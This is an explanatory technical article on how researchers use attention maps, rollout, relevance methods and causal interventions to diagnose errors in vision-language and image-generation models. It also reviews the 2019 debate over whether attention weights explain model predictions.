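# Attention maps and causal tests for diagnosing failures in multimodal models

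## How multimodal models use context and where they can fail to follow it

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one kind of data, most often text and images. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. An image generator turns a written request, sometimes with a picture attached, into a new picture. A unified multimodal model does both with a single network. All of them make mistakes. A vision-language model may call a blue banana yellow, and a generator may draw a brown chair when asked for a green one. To find out why, researchers often use an attention map, a picture or table of the weights the model gave to different parts of its input. Whether such a map can show the cause of an error depends on what attention does inside these models and on how many different things could have gone wrong.

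### Tokens, layers and attention

Most of these models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are units of input or output such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

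Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward step, which transforms each token separately. Information can therefore pass from one token to another only through attention. Both steps add their results to the token's existing hidden state, which builds up over the layers.

For the attention step, the model multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information is relevant to the token, the key encodes what kind of information the token has, and the value is the content that moves. The whole step is then

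$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. $K^T$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The product $QK^T$ gives a score for every pair of tokens, which is high where the query of one matches the key of the other. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. For tokens $i$ and $j$,

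$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share that token $i$ gives to token $j$. What token $i$ receives is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If the scaled scores of one token against three others are 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the token receives 67% of the first value vector, 24% of the next and 9% of the last.

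Attention divides dot products by $\sqrt{d}$ to help the model train. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large (if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the product has variance $d$), and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where the model barely learns.

A layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins the results. The original transformer had eight heads per attention step, with $d$ equal to 64. Setting a connection's score to minus infinity before the softmax makes its weight exactly zero. Language models use this technique, called masking, to stop each token from attending to later ones.

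### Three ways for image and text to meet

The architecture determines which tokens can take information from which others, and therefore the routes by which a detail in an input image can reach the output.

In a vision-language model, the image becomes part of the prompt. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design. A vision encoder converts the image into feature vectors, a small merger network compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token, and a language model processes the visual tokens together with the words. Words after the image can attend to its tokens as they do to earlier words, and the model computes the next word of its answer from the hidden state of the last token.

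Some recent models add image features at later layers of the language model as well as in the prompt, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines nine such models and distinguishes three implementations. Qwen3-VL takes features from several layers of the vision encoder and adds them to matching layers of the language model. These features cover the same grid of patches as the image tokens in the prompt. The original DeepStack instead adds close-up crops, which bring four times as many tokens for a square photograph. A visual detail can therefore enter such a model above the lowest layers, so an attention map of those layers would not show it.

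Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at every step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) conditioned this process on text through cross-attention, with queries from the noisy image and keys and values from the encoded prompt. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) writes the weight of word $j$ on pixel $i$ as $M_{ij}$. One column of $M$, reshaped to match the image, makes a heat map for one word, and in their examples the pixels of a bear give high weight to "bear". The weights also affect the image. When Hertz and colleagues copied the maps from a picture of a lemon cake into the generation of other cakes, the composition stayed the same. In these older generators, information flows only from text to image, because the text encoder finishes processing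 the prompt before cross-attention uses it.

Newer generators removed that separation. *SHIFT* (2026) describes the change from older U-Nets to diffusion transformers, where text and image patches are both token sequences and interact through joint attention. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes a small model of the FLUX.2 family in which each of the tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ is the text part stacked on the visual part, as in $Q=[Q_{\text{text}};Q_{\text{vis}}]$, so any token can attend to any other. The model's first five blocks keep separate weights for text and image tokens (double-stream blocks), and the next twenty apply the same weights to both (single-stream blocks).

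A reference image, which the user supplies with the request, fits easily into this scheme. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) appended its tokens to those of the image being generated and shifted their position codes so that the model could tell the two apart. In the later FLUX.2, text tokens, reference tokens and noise tokens, which become the new image, share one attention operation. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* that text and image therefore no longer meet in a single layer, which matters for anyone trying to trace an error.

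*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes BAGEL, a unified model with two sets of transformer weights, one for understanding text and images and one for generating images. The two sets share self-attention at every layer. Two encoders process each input image, one to capture its content and the other to preserve its low-level appearance. BAGEL divides the sequence into segments that each contain one type of token, and a token may attend to everything in earlier segments. Within a segment, text tokens attend only backwards, while image tokens attend in both directions. So the model's representation of an instruction can include information from a reference image only if the image comes first. ILLUME-X, a unified model described in *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (Wang, Chen and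 colleagues, 2026), uses the same design.

*G²TR* (2026) contrasts BAGEL with InternVL-U, which attaches a specialised image-generation head to an existing vision-language model. Deng and colleagues had argued against connecting a language model to an external generator through only a few tokens, because this can lose information from a long context.

### An instruction that depends on its context

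A context-dependent instruction is one whose meaning depends on other material in the input, such as an image, an example or earlier text. "Draw a chair in this colour" is context-dependent, while "Draw a green chair" means the same thing whatever surrounds it. People often write context-dependent requests. Batifol and colleagues show several prompts that begin "Using this style", and one, given after a picture of a bird, that reads "There are now two of these birds."

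The chair request comes from a test by Ge and colleagues. The reference image is a plain field of one of eight colours, and the instruction has the form "draw a *<object>* in this color", with eight possible objects. Five random starting noises for each combination give 320 tasks. The text never names the colour, so if the chair's colour consistently matches the reference across the colours, the model must have taken it from the reference. The request is a good running example because only one fact, the colour, has to get from the reference to the output.

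### Four places where the request can fail

If the reference is green but the model generates a brown chair, at least four faults could be responsible. The aim of diagnosis is to identify which one.

The model may never have encoded the colour, in which case the hidden states of the reference tokens would not distinguish green from brown. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested this common suspicion about vision-language models with 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 favoured the usual colour over the visible one on 212 of them. Its hidden states for the altered and normal pictures differed about as much on those 212 as on the other 281. Nine of the ten models gave a similar result or a larger difference on the failures. The tenth, LLaVA-v1.5, had a 20% larger difference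 on its successes, though it failed only 33 times. This is fairly good evidence that the models encode large, obvious colours, but weaker evidence that they encode small details. A difference between two hidden states also doesn't prove that the model represents the specific colour blue.

The reference tokens may also encode green without the green reaching the tokens that need it. Ge and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. They blocked the noise tokens from attending to the reference, and then also cut the reference off from the text tokens from a chosen layer onward. The chair lost its green when the cut came early, but kept it fully when the cut came after the tenth single-stream block. So the colour had travelled from the reference into the text tokens and from there into the picture. Tokens that pick up information and pass it on like this are called relay tokens, and the colour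 in FLUX.2 usually travels through them. Low attention from the new picture to the reference therefore does not show that the colour was lost.

Even when colour information from the image reaches the point where the model forms its answer, a strongly learned association, such as chairs being brown, can override it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call this arbitration failure and consider it the main cause of the wrong answers about bananas in their study. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) follows one case through a model's written reasoning. The model first correctly notes the blue in the image, but a few steps later, when it has to assign a colour to the apple, it writes red. The wording of the question can also affect which colour the model gives. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs runs that have the same image, such as a blue strawberry,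 but different prompts, one asking for the visible colour and the other for the usual one. It then measures how often copying a single internal component from one run to the other flips the answer from red to blue. Other text in the prompt, such as a mention of a red cushion, might also override the colour in the image.

Finally, the model may settle on a green chair but draw it badly. *UReason* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) had unified models reason in writing about a request before drawing. An automatic judge found BAGEL's reasoning correct in 93.4% of cases. In 75.4% of the errors the researchers analysed, the written description of the intended picture was correct but the picture did not match it. Given a human-checked description of the right picture, BAGEL still succeeded only 69.6% of the time, so poor drawing explains a substantial part of the failures. It probably does not explain all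 of the 75.4%, because BAGEL's accuracy rose steeply when the researchers deleted the original request and the intermediate reasoning and kept only the final prompt that the model had written for itself. That looks more like other text outweighing a correct target, and the two faults are easy to confuse.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of the brown chair can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who knew enough about the model to judge an explanation would not need it. They also think that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation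 is for a given model and task.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One heat map highlights the lungs, another highlights the word "cough", and a clinician would find both sensible. But the model may have relied on "cough" alone, because the word often accompanies pneumonia in its training data, and the maps would look the same if it had used both the X-ray and the notes.

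Swapping in a healthy X-ray should affect the prediction if the model used the X-ray, but not if it used only the word. Any explanation of an error also implies what would have happened under a change. If the chair is brown because the model ignored the reference, then it would have been green had the model not ignored it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank such claims on three levels: whether A goes along with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence from a lower level does not establish a claim at a higher one. An attention map alone is evidence at the lowest level, so it cannot establish why the chair is brown, which is a claim at the highest level.

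For the chair, the four possible faults come with different commitments:

| Explanation of the brown chair | What it implies about a change |
|---|---|
| The colour was never encoded | Rerouting attention inside the model would not help; supplying the colour from outside would |
| It was encoded but not carried | Placing the colour on the tokens that lacked it would turn the chair green |
| It was carried but outweighed | Weakening the competitor would turn the chair green, with the reference left as it is |
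| The target was right, the drawing wrong | A stronger colour signal would do little; a better drawing stage would |

Researchers test these claims by blocking attention between chosen tokens (attention knockout) or by copying hidden states from one run into another (activation patching). A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, can show whether those states contain the colour, but not whether the model uses it. In image generators, the same prompt gives a very different picture from a different starting noise, so comparing one chair before and after a change requires keeping the noise fixed, and a general claim requires testing many chairs. Joshi and colleagues add that a change that repairs one run is not enough on its own to support a claim about other inputs.

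These tests also have limits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that no one can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies can disagree. These tests can still rule out explanations, which a heat map alone rarely does. For example, a bright patch over the green reference would be consistent with a model that found no usable colour there, one that found green but used brown instead, and one that chose green but rendered it badly.

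## How an attention map is made and what it leaves out

Suppose a vision-language model receives a photograph of a blue banana and the question "What colour is this banana?", and it answers "yellow". To make a heat map for this answer, a researcher must reduce many attention weights to one number per image patch. For every pair of tokens, a transformer has one attention weight per head in every layer. BERT-base, a fairly small text model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 weights for each pair. The researcher must choose which weights to use and how to combine them, and several reasonable choices give different heat maps.

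### From weights to a picture

The researcher begins by choosing a query token, the token whose incoming information the map will describe. The model computes "yellow" from the last prompt token, so the weights that produced it are in that token's row. The row of "yellow" itself is computed only at the next step. The word "banana" in the question also has a row, and its map might cover the fruit neatly even though the answer was wrong. Some maps use a column of the table, which holds the attention that one token receives. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows such maps for patches in a vision encoder. An ordinary patch received attention mainly from its neighbours, while a few unusual patches received it from all over the object or the background.

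An attention map also depends on which layer it comes from. In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) gave a model three prompts about one picture containing a menu board and a wall clock. In the early and final layers, the map highlighted nearly the same regions for all three prompts. In the middle layers, it highlighted the menu board when the prompt asked for the price of an espresso and the clock when it asked for the time. A map of the last layer could therefore suggest that the model ignored the question, and an average over all layers would make the difference between prompts harder to see.

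Heads also differ within a layer. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, discarded every head that gave less than 0.2 of its attention weight to the image. A few image patches attract attention whatever the text, so they ranked the remaining heads by the share of their image weight that went to all the other patches. Heads with a high share tended to highlight the object in the question, such as a skateboard or a red coat, while heads with a low share gave vague, scattered patterns.

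Most maps average the weights across heads, and this can change which patch gets the highest weight. Suppose one head out of four gives the banana 0.40 and the other three give it 0.02, while all four give 0.15 to a patch of wall. The mean is 0.115 for the banana and 0.15 for the wall. If the researcher instead keeps the largest weight from any head, the banana gets 0.40 and the wall gets 0.15.

The researcher then rescales the numbers to fit a colour scale. A common rule subtracts the smallest weight and divides by the range, so that the lowest patch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Weights of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 then look exactly like weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the reader cannot tell when the image received almost no attention. A single patch with a huge weight also makes the rest of the picture dark. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain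 Multimodal LLMs*, scaled image patches and text tokens together, which at least lets a reader see when some text scores higher than every part of the image.

The last steps put the numbers back into the image grid and enlarge it to the size of the photograph. On a grid of 36 by 36, each number covers a square of 30 pixels in a photograph 1,080 pixels wide. Copying the number across the square gives visible blocks, while smooth interpolation gives a soft blob whose outline comes from the interpolation, not the model. The grid's position also matters, since an object may fall inside one cell or across four. In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) averaged maps of the same word made at three image sizes, and their main measure of agreement with human outlines rose from 31.57 to 36.65 out of 100. They built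 these maps from hidden states instead of attention weights, but both kinds of map use the same grid.

### Mean weight and total weight

Researchers often compare groups of tokens instead of drawing a picture, for example to find out whether a model attended more to the image or to the instruction. They can add up the weights in each group or take the mean per token, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose the token that produces the answer gives its weight as follows, with the rest going to other tokens:

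| Group | Tokens | Total weight | Mean weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 400 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| Instruction | 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The image has four times the total weight of the instruction, but the instruction has ten times the mean weight. The total is each group's share of the mixture, and it tends to grow with the number of tokens. The mean corrects for length but is low for a large image in which only a few patches matter. Either measure can be used, but a claim that a model "attends more to the text" is unclear unless the researcher names the measure. The same problem arises when researchers compare attention to prompt and reasoning tokens in BAGEL.

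### Following attention through the layers

A map of one layer shows only the last step of a longer route. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer $\ell$ they averaged the heads into one table $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ and mixed it with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the part of a token's state that the layer carries over unchanged. They then multiplied the tables of all $L$ layers:

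$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

In a two-layer example with a patch, a word and a final token, the word gives 0.9 of its first-layer attention to the patch, while the final token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the final token gives 0.8 of its attention to the word and none to the patch. The final token therefore never attends directly to the patch in either layer. Rollout halves the 0.8 and 0.9 weights and multiplies them, giving $0.4\times0.45=0.18$ for the path from the patch through the word to the final token. Rollout can thus detect a relay token that a single map misses.

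Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced the input words one at a time with a blank and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout, and 0.70 for attention flow, a variant that treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. The gain nearly vanished on a pretrained sentiment model, where they compared against gradients instead and found last-layer correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

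Rollout also fits generative models less well. Abnar and Zuidema worked with a model in which every token could attend to every other, and they expected rollout to be biased towards early tokens in models where each token sees only earlier ones. *AtMan* (2023) instead reports large false highlights on the last two image patches in such a model, possibly because of the same restriction. Rollout's factor of 0.5 also assumes that attention and the carried-over state matter equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as an exact history of the hidden states.

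### Maps for a particular output

Rollout never uses the model's output scores, so it gives the same map for "blue" as for "yellow". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers and contrasts rollout with Grad-CAM, which is specific to one output. Grad-CAM weights the model's internal features by the gradient of the chosen output's score, which is the rate at which the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every input token has a share. Some methods combine relevance with attention or attention gradients. Grad-CAM and the relevance methods can all give "blue" and "yellow" separate maps, but a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change and may poorly predict what happens when a patch is removed.

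Diffusion models compute new attention weights at every denoising step, so a map also depends on which steps it includes. DAAM (Diffusion Attentive Attribution Maps) estimates a map for each word of the prompt by combining cross-attention weights. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (Xiao and Legrady, 2026) used DAAM to record maps from Stable Diffusion v1.5 over 30 steps, for 60 prompts with 16 starting noises each. The maps shifted considerably in the early steps and settled later, which a single final map does not show. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" stayed on the fruit and the map for "table" spread across the surface below it. An adjective's map usually covers the same region as its noun's, so a map for "red" that covers the apple is expected and does not prove that the word made the apple red.

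Xiao and Legrady warn that viewers may read such maps as proof of cause, and they do not claim that the pattern over time carries over to newer generators such as Flux. A word also has a map only if it appears in the prompt, so the request "draw a chair in this color" produces no map for "green".

### Token Activation Map

The Token Activation Map of Li and colleagues does not use attention weights for the image. For each word of the answer, it multiplies the hidden states of the image tokens by the vector that the model's output step uses to score that word. The method sets negative products to zero, so only patches with positive products light up.

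Li and colleagues found that words from earlier in an answer contaminate these maps. In one caption, the map for "fork" also lit up the areas for "plate", which the model had already written. To correct this, they average the maps of the earlier tokens, giving more weight to those most related to the current word, then scale this average to best fit the current map and subtract it. A filter then removes isolated bright dots.

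They judged each method by how well its maps for object words overlapped with human outlines (object score) and how empty its maps stayed for words such as "is" and "the" (function score). The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO Caption, a set of captioned photographs, with the method of Liang and colleagues, ERCR, added from their own paper:

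| Method | Object score | Function score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| Attention rollout | 5.74 | 96.50 | 10.83 |
| Attn-LRP (relevance) | 9.92 | 52.41 | 16.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Token Activation Map | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| ERCR | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 |

Rollout's function score is high mainly because its maps are nearly empty. The filter also deserves some suspicion, because removing it lowers Token Activation Map's combined score from 39.10 to 33.84 without changing the model or its hidden states.

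Li and colleagues say that these scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They argue that tests that blank out parts of the image don't suit generative models, because the model then writes a different text and the original word may not appear. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the original answer fixed and recalculating the probability of the same word. Blanking the 30% of the image that a map ranked highest lowered the word's log-probability by 2.18 for Token Activation Map and 2.40 for ERCR, compared with 1.96 for the plain map without subtraction or filtering. On InternVL2.5-2B, the drop was 0.44 for the plain map and 1.79 for Token Activation Map. So the better-looking maps also found regions that mattered more to the word.

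When the image comes before the question, its tokens cannot attend to the question, so their hidden states are the same whatever the user asks, and so is the map for "fork" before subtraction. That map can show where the image tokens encode something fork-like, but not whether the model used those tokens to answer a particular question.

### Value vectors

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output. Suppose a token gives a weight of 0.7 to a patch of wall whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.3 to the banana, whose value vector has length 2. Their contributions have lengths $0.7\times0.1=0.07$ and $0.3\times2=0.6$. In the heat map, the wall is more than twice as bright as the banana, even though the banana contributes more than eight times as much.

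Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this in BERT. They rewrote the head's output as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix. They then compared the weights with the lengths $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$. BERT gives very large weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, but the separator's vectors are short and contribute little. Across heads and texts, the weight on a separator and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so there the weights were less misleading, though still incomplete. The length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average, and in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

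Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect still has to put its weight somewhere. Putting it on a token with a short value vector does little harm because that token adds little to the head's output. This may explain an earlier finding, discussed by Kobayashi and colleagues, that changing the weights on separator tokens barely affected BERT's predictions. It is also relevant to experiments that alter the attention weights of text classifiers.

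Length is also an imperfect measure, because two long contributions in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long contribution may point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. Value-weighted maps still improve on raw weights, and they need only numbers the model already computes.

### Mixing between tokens

A heat map shows each attention weight at the position in the image where its token started. But by a middle layer, a token that began as a patch of wall may hold information about the banana next to it.

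*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to each hidden state in a text model. By the sixth layer, for 18% of tokens, some other token had contributed more to the hidden state than the token itself had. In the last two layers the figure was 30%. Even so, the hidden state often still revealed which token it had started from. This incomplete mixing is probably why many heat maps look sensible, but because some mixing does occur, a bright patch may not have supplied the information its position suggests.

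In vision-language models, image patches usually attend to one another in the vision encoder, so the image tokens that reach the language model already contain information from other patches. Text tokens then take up information from the image too, so a map of the final token's attention to the image misses any image information that reached the final token through other tokens.

### Attention sinks

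An attention sink is a token that receives high attention weight whatever the question but contributes little content. Kang and colleagues found such tokens among the image patches of several vision-language models. In their maps, the same irrelevant patches received high attention for both "knife" and "cup", which suggested that something about the patches themselves caused it.

They traced it to a few entries of the hidden state that take on enormous values, known as massive activations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are entries 1415 and 2533 out of several thousand, and the same entries are huge for the marker that opens every text, a well-known sink in language models. To identify sinks automatically, they divided the size of each such entry by the root mean square of the whole hidden state and kept the larger result:

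$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in D_{\text{sink}}}\frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}x[k]^2}}$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $D$ is its number of entries and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of sink entries, which depends on the underlying language model. Among patches with high attention weight, $\phi$ fell into two clearly separate groups. Kang and colleagues counted a token as a sink if its $\phi$ was at least 20. Sinks were somewhat more likely than other patches to lie in the background (90.5% against 82.9% on one set of images and 93.7% against 90.5% on another), so position alone would be a poor way to find them.

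Kang and colleagues then stopped the text tokens from attending to the sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B and asked the model whether objects were present in pictures. Accuracy hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens clearly lowered it. This comparison somewhat favours their conclusion that the sinks matter little, because they picked new random tokens at every layer, which disrupts more of the image than blocking a fairly stable set of sinks. But the sinks' value-weighted contributions were also much smaller than those of other image tokens, which supports the same conclusion.

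They then reused the attention that the sinks receive. In the heads that focus on the image, their method takes 60% of the weight from all sinks, including those in the text, and shares it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. If a head gives 0.5 to sinks and 0.2 to ordinary patches, 0.3 moves across and the patches end up with 0.5. All six models improved on every benchmark, usually by a small amount. On GQA, a test of questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.0 to 63.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B from 64.5 to 64.7. When they applied the change to every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored zero. Some heads therefore seem to need to put weight on sinks, even if the sinks add little content.

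Luo and colleagues argue that a second kind of token has been confused with these sinks. Three to five patches per image leave the vision encoder with unusually long vectors, and in the language model they attract much more attention than ordinary patches. Their large values are in other entries (982, 2494 and 3263 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), so a threshold on the usual sink entries isn't designed to detect them. Decoding these tokens in isolation gave results strongly associated with the main object of the picture, such as "cat" or "person". Keeping only these tokens worked well for questions about the whole scene, and removing them helped with questions about details. They therefore don't fit the definition of an attention sink, and deleting every suspiciously bright patch from a map could remove real evidence.

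Their figures also show that mean and total attention can rank groups of tokens differently. Each of these tokens received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary patch. But five of them together received under 6%, while a hundred ordinary patches received about 15%.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely disregards the vision encoder's unusual tokens and that the language model's own sinks arise separately. Other work disagrees and the question is unresolved, so it seems safest to check for both kinds in the model at hand. A simpler check is to ask an unrelated question about the same image and see which patches stay bright.

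The threshold of Kang and colleagues does not carry over to image generators. In *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found massive activations in every image token of Stable Diffusion 3 and similar models, again in fixed entries. Because every token has them, these activations cannot identify a few irrelevant patches. Disrupting them largely preserved the picture's content but degraded details such as eyes and hair.

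### Feed-forward layers

Attention weights don't show what the feed-forward step does to a token. Value-weighted maps of a single head also omit this, as does rollout, whose formula contains only the attention tables and the carried-over state. Relevance propagation passes back through the feed-forward layers, and Token Activation Map uses hidden states that already include their effects, but neither shows what a particular feed-forward layer changed.

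In the banana example, suppose the final token collects "blue" from the picture and "banana" from the question. A feed-forward layer could then strengthen "blue", or it could respond to "banana" by adding the usual yellow. The attention weights up to that point, and any map made from them, would be identical in both cases. Feed-forward layers can also shape the attention pattern itself. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work on language models that traced the sink at the opening marker to the feed-forward steps of the first layers, and they suspect that image sinks have a similar origin.

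## The dispute over attention as explanation

Even a carefully made attention map shows only which tokens received weight. The claim that those tokens caused the model's answer goes further, and two 2019 papers disagreed about it. Both studied small text classifiers, but researchers still cite them to criticize or defend attention maps from much larger models.

### The case against attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is mainly about a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so that each word's hidden state also carries information about its neighbours. A single attention layer gives every hidden state a weight, and the model predicts from the weighted average. Jain and Wallace trained these models on seven two-way classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and detecting diabetes in hospital records, and on question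 answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. To check agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. These are average values for four of the tasks, with a range where the two classes differed:

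| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simpler model in the last column processes each word separately before attention. Its much higher values support Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the problem comes from the LSTM mixing information across words. The LSTM's attention weights apply to hidden states that each reflect many words, but the heat map shows each weight on a single word.

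A low correlation can't show which measure is wrong, and Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as the truth. They also admitted that Kendall's τ counts the order of irrelevant words, which adds noise. But gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, so noise is probably not the only cause of the low correlations with attention.

They then kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had started with a very high weight. For a negative film review in which the model had highlighted "waste", the median change in the output was 0.006.

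Finally, they searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged, allowing a shift of up to 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. The weights they found often had a divergence near 0.69 from the originals. In the film review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

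The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternatives fairly similar to the original weights. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in the record strongly indicate the diagnosis, so the model needs to attend to them.

### The reply

Alternative weights are easy to find when hidden states have similar effects on the output. Suppose three hidden states would push the output score by 2, 2 and −1 at full weight, and the model gives them weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is $1.6+0.2-0.1=1.7$. Exchanging the first two weights also gives 1.7, although the heat map now highlights a different word. Putting the 0.8 on the last word gives $0.2+0.2-0.8=-0.4$, which flips the prediction. So the weights do affect the output, even though another set can give the same score.

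*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) argues that attention offers one explanation of a model's output, not the only possible one. An average film review has 179 attention weights, which the model reduces to a single number, so many combinations of weights will give the same result. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still relies on this argument, and checks its attention-based explanations by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

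Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and had searched for alternative weights separately for each text. No one had shown that a single trained model would produce all those alternatives. So they trained one to match the original model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, the new model matched the original's accuracy, its predictions differed by 0.014 on average, and its weights differed by 0.405. Trained models can therefore make similar predictions with different heat maps, but for the same change in prediction, their weights generally differed less from the original's than those found by the text-by-text search.

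They added a few checks on whether the original weights mean anything. One check replaced the learned weights with equal ones. Another gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation, to test whether they pick out useful words. The table gives F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy up to a maximum of 1. The last column uses a more extreme rival than the one just described.

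| Task | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

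On two news tasks, equal attention weights did almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks from their argument because attention weights can't explain much about a model that doesn't need attention. They also retrained the original model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, this alone produced very different weights, which makes the extreme alternatives found by search less impressive for that group.

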